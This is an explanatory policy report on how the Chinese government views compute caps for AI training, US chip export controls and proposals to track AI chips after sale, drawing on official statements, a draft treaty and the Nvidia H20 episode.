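# China's government on compute restrictions, chip export controls and chip tracking

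## Background: limits on AI compute and China's 2023 governance initiative

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some AI safety researchers propose a cap to slow or stop the development of the most capable systems. Most of that development happens in the United States and China, so a cap without China would achieve little.

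The Chinese government has published no position on limiting AI compute. Readers can only infer its view from its general proposals for governing AI, its complaints about US restrictions on chip sales, its reaction to the tracking of chips after sale, and its answers in 2026 to calls for a slowdown. The most important of the general proposals is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023.

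### What a cap would limit, and how anyone would check it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, such as multiplications. Each operation is one FLOP.

Developers make AI models more capable by using more compute and by finding better algorithms. Algorithms are ideas that can be sent by email, but compute comes from physical chips, which a government can at least try to count. Counting is feasible to attempt because the chips are expensive and specialised, they pass through a concentrated supply chain, and training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) requires thousands of them in one place.

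One detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit concerned that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

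To make those numbers enforceable, the treaty would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a real training run might reach 40% of that. At that rate, the 16 chips allowed outside monitored facilities would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

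Existing chips are harder to find than newly made ones, which come from few factories. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies look for existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power-consumption readings, short-notice inspections and whistleblower tips. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would not be enough, because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

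Besides not training very large models, a state that signed would have to locate its chips, open its data centres to inspectors, withhold chips from countries that stayed outside the agreement, and restrict part of its own AI research. The research restrictions follow from an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, after two years a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would reach the ability that required 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

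### Who speaks for China, and with what authority

The foreign ministry handles AI diplomacy. The commerce ministry handles trade controls, including China's replies to US chip rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and data security and is one of the main regulators of AI within China. A cap like the one above would involve all three bodies because it would be a treaty, would govern the supply of chips, and would put monitoring equipment or foreign inspectors inside Chinese data centres.

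Their statements do not all have the same authority. In The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), Alice Miller, a specialist in Chinese official media, gives the usual rule that a comment's authority depends on the rank of whoever issues it. By that rule, a speech by Xi, who heads both the party and the state, has the most authority, though such speeches tend to be general. A published document has the rank of the body that issued it, and officials have normally weighed its wording, so single words are worth reading closely. A spokesperson's answer gives the ministry's position that day. It is official and often the only statement on record about a particular event, but the foreign ministry carries out foreign policy more than it makes it, and a spokesperson is unlikely to announce a new position in reply to a reporter.

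State-media commentary varies widely in how authoritatively it reflects official views. An editorial in *People's Daily* carries high authority because the paper belongs to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Analysts call the paper's "Zhong Sheng" articles quasi-authoritative; the pen name sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the center". These articles repeatedly attack US unilateralism, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reads them as partly an appeal to developing countries. An ordinary news story in the *Global Times*, a nationalist paper from the same publisher, is weaker evidence because it shows little more than what the authorities are content to see in print.

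### The text of the Initiative

The Initiative ranks high by this measure. Xi announced it in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. A foreign ministry spokesperson listed its core components the same day (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration also published the Initiative that day, according to Digital Policy Alert, and China's Ministry of Commerce carried the text on its World Trade Organization site. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, later asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023), which put it on the UN's record but did not make it binding.

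The full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a preamble and eleven paragraphs of principles. Much of it (privacy, bias, ethics review) has little bearing on compute. The most relevant paragraph states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or political system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". Because the right covers development as well as use, a treaty that spread the benefits of AI but reserved the training of models for a few states would not satisfy it. The same paragraph calls for sharing AI knowledge and releasing AI technologies as open source.

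It then states China's opposition to "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development, and to disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The paragraph names no country, but The Diplomat's *China Renews Its Pitch on AI Governance at World Internet Conference* (2023) called it an implicit critique of US export controls, and no other reading seems plausible. Export controls are national rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them.

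The Chinese wording differs slightly from the English. *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a Government of China submission to a UN commission on science and technology, contains both versions. In the Chinese version, China opposes *maliciously* (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI and *maliciously* cutting off the supply chain. The English version omits the adverb both times. Read strictly, the Chinese objection is narrower, because a limit that everyone had accepted for safety reasons would be hard to call malicious. But Beijing would judge what counts as malice, and the adverb is a weak basis for a treaty.

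Under one paragraph of the initiative, companies and states that supply AI products abroad should respect the receiving country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The Chinese version adds that they should accept its jurisdiction. The paragraph does not mention foreign inspectors, but a government that feels this strongly about imported software is unlikely to be comfortable with them.

On safety, China wants "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with management that differs by tier and category. Like the draft treaty, this would sort AI into tiers and treat the higher ones more strictly. However, the Initiative gives no measure for defining the tiers and no level at which development must stop. It also doesn't specify whether each country would run its own tests or an international body would run them for all.

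In the next sentence of the same paragraph, the Initiative says that "R&D entities", meaning laboratories and companies, should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and should build technologies that "can be reviewed, monitored, and traced". It does not go on to say what a state should do if a developer cannot meet this duty. The Initiative asks states themselves for caution in research and development only in the military field, where it says all countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible.

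In the initiative's last paragraph, China supports discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but does not propose one. It also wants developing countries to have more voice, and "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all. An earlier paragraph calls for a gradual approach, "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", and consensus, which would allow any participant to block a rule.

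Neither the English nor the Chinese text of the Initiative mentions compute, chips, numerical thresholds, limits on training, or inspection. The closest it comes to verification (the means by which parties to an agreement check on one another) is the phrase "reviewed, monitored, and traced", which refers to AI technologies, with no mention of hardware or of who would do the reviewing.

### One day after the US chip rules

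The initiative's omission of compute thresholds is less surprising given its timing. On 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's speech, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its export controls on advanced chips for China. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) summarises the rules, which set numerical thresholds for a chip's total performance and performance density. They applied to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. An official in Beijing that week would probably have seen compute thresholds as a tool of American trade policy.

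The Initiative's language, though, is older than the US rules of the previous day, so it should not be read as a reply to them. The commerce ministry replied to the rules on 18 October, as Associated Press' *China protests Biden's 'improper' new chip controls* (2023) reported. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, traced the Initiative's language to a Chinese position paper of November 2022, which already denounced "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology, and to a speech of July 2023 in which Zhang Jun told the Security Council about "exclusive small clubs". The first US chip controls of this kind date from October 2022, so China was objecting to a policy that was already a year old.

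Despite the dispute, China joined the United States two weeks later in signing the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The declaration left each country to write its own risk-based policies.

At a briefing for Chinese and foreign media on 24 November 2023, Gao Lin, a bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI in China, explained why the Initiative contains the supply-chain clause. "If we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?" he asked, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*. His remark carries much less authority than Xi's speech, but it is the clearest early statement that China regards access to the technology as a condition of governing it jointly.

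### More compute, for more countries

China's later texts keep the Initiative's principles and add provisions on AI infrastructure. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), issued in July 2024 by the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, promises to promote "fair distribution of AI infrastructure" and avoid technical barriers. It also recognises every country's right to independent development and makes the UN the "main channel" for governance. That September, China followed with a capacity-building plan that offered to build AI infrastructure jointly with developing countries and to hold ten workshops, mainly for them, by the end of 2025.

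The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which the same conference published on 26 July 2025, calls for more computing power. It is the only one of the four policy texts China sent to the UN commission that November that contains the Chinese word for computing power, 算力. Under the plan, countries should speed up the construction of "intelligent computing power" and data centres, agree on a unified standard system for computing power, and help the Global South gain real access to AI. Leading AI countries should cooperate with developing countries on infrastructure.

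A shared standard for computing power could be useful for a cap on compute, since the parties would need to measure it the same way. China put the standard in a paragraph about building. A separate paragraph on safety covers risk testing, emergency response and ways of tracing AI services, and another includes platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. None of these provisions involves limiting compute or counting chips.

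At the 2025 conference Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Fudan University recounts. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and 29 countries became founding members, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Membership had reached 37 by August. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's priorities as building AI capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a telecommunications body of post-Soviet states, adds common technical standards, interoperability and open source. Neither account lists limits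 or inspections among WAICO's tasks. The United States is not a member, so WAICO could hardly run a cap that depended on both the United States and China.

### What a cap could rest on, and what it would collide with

A negotiator could cite several parts of China's 2023 initiative to support a compute cap. The language on human control is the most useful, because loss of control is the main danger that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. The risk tiers also help, since a FLOP threshold is one way to define a tier, though a crude one. Inspectors could cite "reviewed, monitored, and traced", and in the UN clause China at least accepts that AI may need an international institution. Even "equal rules" helps, because a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would apply equally to American and Chinese companies.

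Equal *rights* are harder to reconcile with the draft treaty. It would leave existing models in use, so whoever had trained the strongest ones before it was signed would keep the advantage. A country that had trained nothing would keep its right to use AI but lose its right to develop AI above the ceiling. The treaty's restrictions on research would also conflict with China's call to share AI knowledge and publish AI technologies as open source.

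An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. This would give Beijing more power than any consensus body at the UN could, which may appeal to China. But it would find the arrangement awkward to defend to the developing countries whose voice it has promised to raise. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying, at the launch of China's own organisation, that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries".

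The treaty and the Initiative conflict most over chips. Treaty members would apply export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. As a member, China would belong to an exclusive group that restricts other countries' AI through the supply chain, which is very nearly what the Initiative condemns, and some of the restricted countries might be members of China's new organisation. The data centres in the Action Plan would conflict with the treaty less than they seem to, because the treaty would mainly restrict training and let countries run existing models. But any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to accept monitoring, whether in China, Laos or Kenya.

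Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging countries to join by offering them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This would partly meet Gao Lin's condition. It is unclear from the Chinese texts of 2023 to 2025 whether access to chips that a country may not use for large training runs would count as "developing together".

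## China's condemnation of US chip export controls

The United States has restricted China's access to compute since October 2022 without capping what American companies may train. Chinese officials have responded to each round of restrictions in much the same words. Their statements are the fullest evidence of how Beijing regards compute restrictions, but they all concern one-sided restrictions. Only some of their criticisms depend on the restrictions being one-sided.

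### The rules of October 2022 and the WTO complaint

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips, supercomputer components and equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory could need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer. BIS justified the rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) by saying that China used such technology to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses.

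Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied the next day that the United States was abusing trade measures to maintain its "technological hegemony" (Reuters, 2022). Six days later she also accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and of destabilising global supply chains for political purposes (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022*, 2022). Chinese officials have repeated both of these charges ever since.

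On 12 December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In the complaint, which the WTO circulated in Spanish as *Estados Unidos* (2022), China said export controls should promote global security and make responsible exports easier, within international commitments on non-proliferation (stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction). It named agreements including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. China counted about 2,800 items on the US control list, roughly 1,000 more than the international regime covers, and cited the difference as evidence of misuse.

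China's best evidence was the US government's own account of its aims. The complaint cites a US statute under which national security requires the country to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. It also cites a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. China concluded that the rules were disguised trade restrictions meant to preserve an advantage. This overstates the point, because a lead in a technology with military uses can also be a security aim, but the US government had openly made the size of its lead a goal.

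Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade* that Chinese delegates at a WTO meeting in November 2022 also complained that the United States had imposed the controls without any basis in multilateral regimes and had then compelled other countries to follow.

The US trade office answered that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). The US ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), went further in a letter to Taiwan's representative, writing that WTO dispute settlement can neither review nor resolve such issues. Trade lawyers disagree about whether it can. According to Kanth, a WTO panel rejected the US argument that national security justified its steel tariffs in the same month as China's complaint, because the United States had not imposed them in a war or comparable emergency.

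The complaint had little chance of getting China more chips. The losing side in a WTO case can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has not functioned for years because the United States blocks appointments to it. The South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) describes how Washington used this in February 2026, when it appealed a ruling on tax credits in another case brought by China.

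### Huawei's chips in May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend*, BIS thought the chips' makers had probably broken US export controls, so anyone who used the chips risked a violation too. The press release at first applied this to use "anywhere in the world". BIS soon deleted the phrase but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025).

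Read literally, the US guidance applied to a Chinese company using a Chinese chip in China. The US issued it a day after the two governments announced a trade truce in Geneva. On 19 May, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said that the guidance's new wording did not change its substance and that the guidance seriously violated the Geneva consensus, according to CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025). Foreign Minister Wang Yi called the guidance "blatant unilateral bullying" the next day.

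On 21 May, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, would risk breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang Keju, China Daily, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). The ministry's spokesperson also said the United States was denying other nations the right to develop advanced chips and AI.

Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains that Article 12 of the law forbids anyone to implement a foreign state's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. Officials can summon an offender and order it to change its conduct, and the injured Chinese party can sue for damages. A company might therefore break Chinese law if it stopped buying Ascend chips for fear of BIS, and American law if it kept buying them. The Chinese law has no waiver for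 companies in this position. But Geopolitechs found only one publicly known case under Article 12, in which a Chinese shipbuilder got a European customer to obtain an American licence and pay a bill of nearly ¥100 million. The main effect of the ministry's warning was probably to frighten corporate lawyers rather than to prepare for prosecutions.

### Chips outside China in 2026

A Chinese AI company can use chips outside China by owning them through a foreign subsidiary, or by renting them by the hour in a Malaysian data centre and sending its work over the internet. In 2026 BIS acted against both practices.

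Under US guidance of 31 May 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent in mainland China or Macau, wherever that company operates. Trade lawyers said this mostly clarified existing rules, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). China's commerce ministry gave a routine response on 4 June. Its spokesperson He Yongqian accused the United States of repeatedly abusing export controls in the name of national security and urged it to stop discriminating against China, according to *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (Yan, 2026). The reported remarks contained no threat of countermeasures.

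The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the more important rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees, are exempt. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (resale or transfer to a forbidden user), though companies with American parents can avoid this requirement by reporting. BIS added that it might punish countries that tolerate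 evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both responded on 17 November to the US rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the use of one country's law against people and companies in another. He said the rule ran counter to understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the two heads of state had reached those understandings, and promised countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also asked for consultation. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote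 access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Xi was to host Donald Trump in Shenzhen within days and that a trade truce was due to expire in January.

### How strong the American case is

BIS argued in the November rule that large amounts of compute, even in a foreign data centre, could train models that help to design weapons, run cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. If that is right, a ban on shipping chips to China achieves little while Chinese companies can rent the same chips in nearby countries. Stanciuc confirms that such rental was legal until November.

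The evidence for diversion is fairly good. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Public evidence of military use is harder to find. Four days before BIS filed the November rule, reporters asked Mao Ning about claims that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, had bought several Nvidia H200 chips despite the controls. She said she was not aware of the case and that China's position on US chips was "consistent", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

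Even if every such report is true, the controls cover far more than military users. They restrict nearly any Chinese company that wants to train a large model, on the ground that the army might later use the model. This breadth is what Chinese officials mean by "overstretching", and it results from the technology having so many uses.

### What the controls have done to China's compute

Chinese companies are short of compute, partly because of the controls. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that lack of capital is another cause. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even if a Chinese company could buy any Nvidia chip, it would still buy far fewer than Microsoft.

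The shortage is visible to ordinary users. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes how DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, cut off long conversations and capped daily use for free users in November 2026. American companies also limit free users, so these restrictions suggest a shortage but don't show how severe it is.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, compared the total compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, and projected the ratio under two American policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies. Under the tighter one, the US government enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences for H200 sales.

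| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows strongly | Gap in 2030 if it grows weakly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looser | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Tighter | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Rhodium Group expects an outcome between the two. The 2030 figures depend at least as much on Chinese factories as on American policy, and those factories are growing partly because of the controls. Chan testified that Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips. Each of these chips is much weaker than Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. Chan concluded that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may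 speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

### China's own export controls

China also has export controls, and some closely resemble the American ones. In December 2024, one day after another round of US chip rules, the commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These materials are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, during the tariff war, the ministry began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets, among other things. China refines most of the world's supply of rare earths.

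The ministry went much further on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Under its new rules, foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. Officials would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or for AI research with potential military uses. BIS had set almost the same threshold for chip factories in 2022, at 16 or 14 nanometres. The Chinese rules also covered goods moving between two foreign countries, a feature of American law that Beijing calls long-arm jurisdiction.

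The ministry said the rules were not a ban and defended them as necessary for national security and non-proliferation. After Xi and Trump met that October, each side suspended its newest measure for a year. Retaliation had gained China more in a month than its WTO complaint had in nearly three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026.

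The US government accuses China of coercion in turn. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors*, US trade officials found that China exploits foreign dependence on its critical minerals and has the "capacity and willingness to weaponize" that dependence.

Beijing may extend its controls to AI itself. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Beijing was weighing limits on exporting chip designs, training data and model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. A limit on weights would be hard to reconcile with the Initiative's support for open source. Beijing is only reported to be studying these limits, and its motive could as easily be to protect a commercial advantage as to prevent misuse.

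China also accepts export controls that are not retaliation. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 countries coordinate their nuclear exports and decide by consensus, as Real Instituto Elcano's *Multilateral export controls* explains. This membership and the WTO complaint suggest that Beijing objects to being the target of export controls, and to rules it had no part in writing, rather than to export controls as such.

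### The same charges against a mutual limit

No Chinese official said in these replies that China would accept a compute cap that bound American and Chinese companies equally, so China's likely reaction must be inferred from the reasons they gave.

China's charge that the United States overstretches national security would be much weaker against an agreement that capped training runs. China complained that Washington used security as a cover for preserving its lead, and a cap on American training runs would give up part of that lead. American companies, with several times as much compute as Chinese ones, would also have more capacity that they could no longer use for larger runs. The agreement would provide the multilateral basis that China said was missing in 2022. However, China also objected to controls on civilian goods and commercial companies, and a cap would apply to companies training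 chatbots as well as to militaries.

Long-arm jurisdiction would mostly disappear between the parties, because Chinese regulators would enforce the limit in China under Chinese law. Rented chips are harder to handle, because a company could exceed the cap by using a data centre in a third country. Any workable cap therefore needs something close to the November rule. Whether Beijing still objected would probably depend on whether the third country had signed and who checked compliance.

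Consent would also answer the charge of economic coercion for countries that joined a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. The charge would still apply to countries that stayed out, because members would refuse them AI chips. As a member, China would then be doing the coercing, and its rare earth rules suggest Beijing could accept that.

China's complaint that export controls disrupt supply chains would apply almost as fully to a cap on compute enforced through hardware, because such a cap requires licences, chip counts and refused sales, whoever it binds. But China has interrupted mineral supplies when doing so served its interests, so the complaint is a poor guide to what it would refuse.

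China could also still accuse Washington of denying others the right to develop AI, and the accusation would be serious if the chip controls stayed in place alongside the cap. Chinese companies would then face the same cap as American ones but have far fewer chips. Some Americans want roughly this combination. Rhodium Group describes the view, which it associates with the AI company Anthropic, that the United States can risk slowing its own frontier development only if tighter controls also slow China's. China would probably demand relief from the chip controls as part of any deal.

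China's accusation that the United States broke past understandings would matter more under a cap than it does now, because China would be asked to limit its own AI while relying on an American promise. Chinese officials believe, rightly or wrongly, that BIS broke the Geneva consensus within days and an agreement between the two presidents in November 2026. A cap would also need someone to rule on accusations of cheating, and in the WTO case the United States denied that any WTO panel could review its national security measures.

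## The Cyberspace Administration's questioning of Nvidia over the H20 chip

Any agreement to limit compute needs a way to find out where the chips are. In 2025, members of the US Congress proposed compulsory chip tracking, meaning any method of locating an AI chip after its sale, and Beijing had to respond. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to fit within US export rules. The regulator wanted to know whether the chip had a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to read from the chip or control it.

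### From the April ban to the July summons

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025. China had provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue the year before, and in May the company wrote off $4.5 billion of unsold H20s, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. The administration lifted the ban in mid-July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to keep China "addicted" to American technology.

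Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) describes a sharp rise in Chinese scepticism after these remarks. China's commerce ministry denied that it had asked for the ban to end.

On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on social media that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told US agencies to explore location verification on advanced chips to ensure none were in "countries of concern". The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia the following week.

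### What the regulator alleged

In a notice only a few sentences long, the Cyberspace Administration said that Nvidia's chips "have been exposed for having serious security issues", in Geopolitechs' translation. It added that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions on exported chips, and that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. Remote shutdown, or a kill switch, lets someone other than the owner disable a chip from a distance. The official English report, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), says more mildly that the chips "have been alleged to pose" serious risks.

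The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting materials. It did not name specific documents or set a public deadline.

The Cyberspace Administration cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. According to Geopolitechs, one article in each (56, 44 and 64) allows regulators to summon a company when they find a significant security risk. A summons is not normally a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan, or roughly $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was a more serious risk for the company. In 2023 the same regulator took less than two months to fail Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in such a review, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products. Officials did not mention a review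 of Nvidia.

### The bill and the unnamed experts

The lawmakers' proposal was almost certainly the Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced in May 2025. Export Compliance Daily also read the notice this way in *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

The regulator did not name its experts. They were probably the people in a Reuters report of 5 May 2025, which *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025) mentioned when explaining the regulator's concern. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed, and TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*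 identifies one of them as Tim Fist, a former engineer.

If this was the source, the regulator reported the part about tracking fairly but overstated the rest. Foster wanted rules that would stop unlicensed chips from booting, which is close to remote shutdown. But PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* noted at the time that he said only that the technology for tracking chips existed, not necessarily the technology for disabling them.

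On the day of the summons, an Nvidia spokesperson said the company's chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", in a statement quoted in Tang's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). In August the company published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. It argued that nobody should build backdoors or kill switches into chips, because hackers would find them. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. Nvidia did not claim in either denial that its chips cannot be located, and in the August post it even defended optional software that customers control.

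### How a server can tell where a chip is

The method Fist described relies on the time a signal takes to travel. In a typical design, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It cannot be in mainland China, because even Hainan, the island province off China's south coast, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds.

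A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but never nearer. A slow answer fails to confirm that the chip is where it should be, but it is weak evidence of smuggling, since the cable may take a roundabout route or the network may be busy. Silence is also weak evidence, because the owner may have disconnected the chip for innocent reasons. The method also fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another machine.

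The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there could rule out a chip being in China only if the chip's reply took well under 2 milliseconds, and ordinary network equipment can take up much of that time. Fist expected the method to identify only a chip's country.

### Tracking without a backdoor

When a chip answers such a signal, the server can estimate the chip's location. The server gets no information about the model or data on the chip and cannot stop the chip from working. A backdoor would give an outsider that access. Remote shutdown requires a chip that shuts down on an outside command, or one that stops when it no longer receives permission to run.

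In practice the distinction is less reassuring to the chip's owner, because tracking needs trusted code on the chip, and whoever can update that code might later add something worse. A Chinese security official could accept everything in the last section and still not want an American company to maintain the code.

The bill's drafters tried to keep the functions separate. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that a draft avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited any feature that could disable a chip "without due process". The draft also left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, for after further study. These limits protect American customers fairly well but are unlikely to reassure Chinese customers, because the US government would be responsible for the due process.

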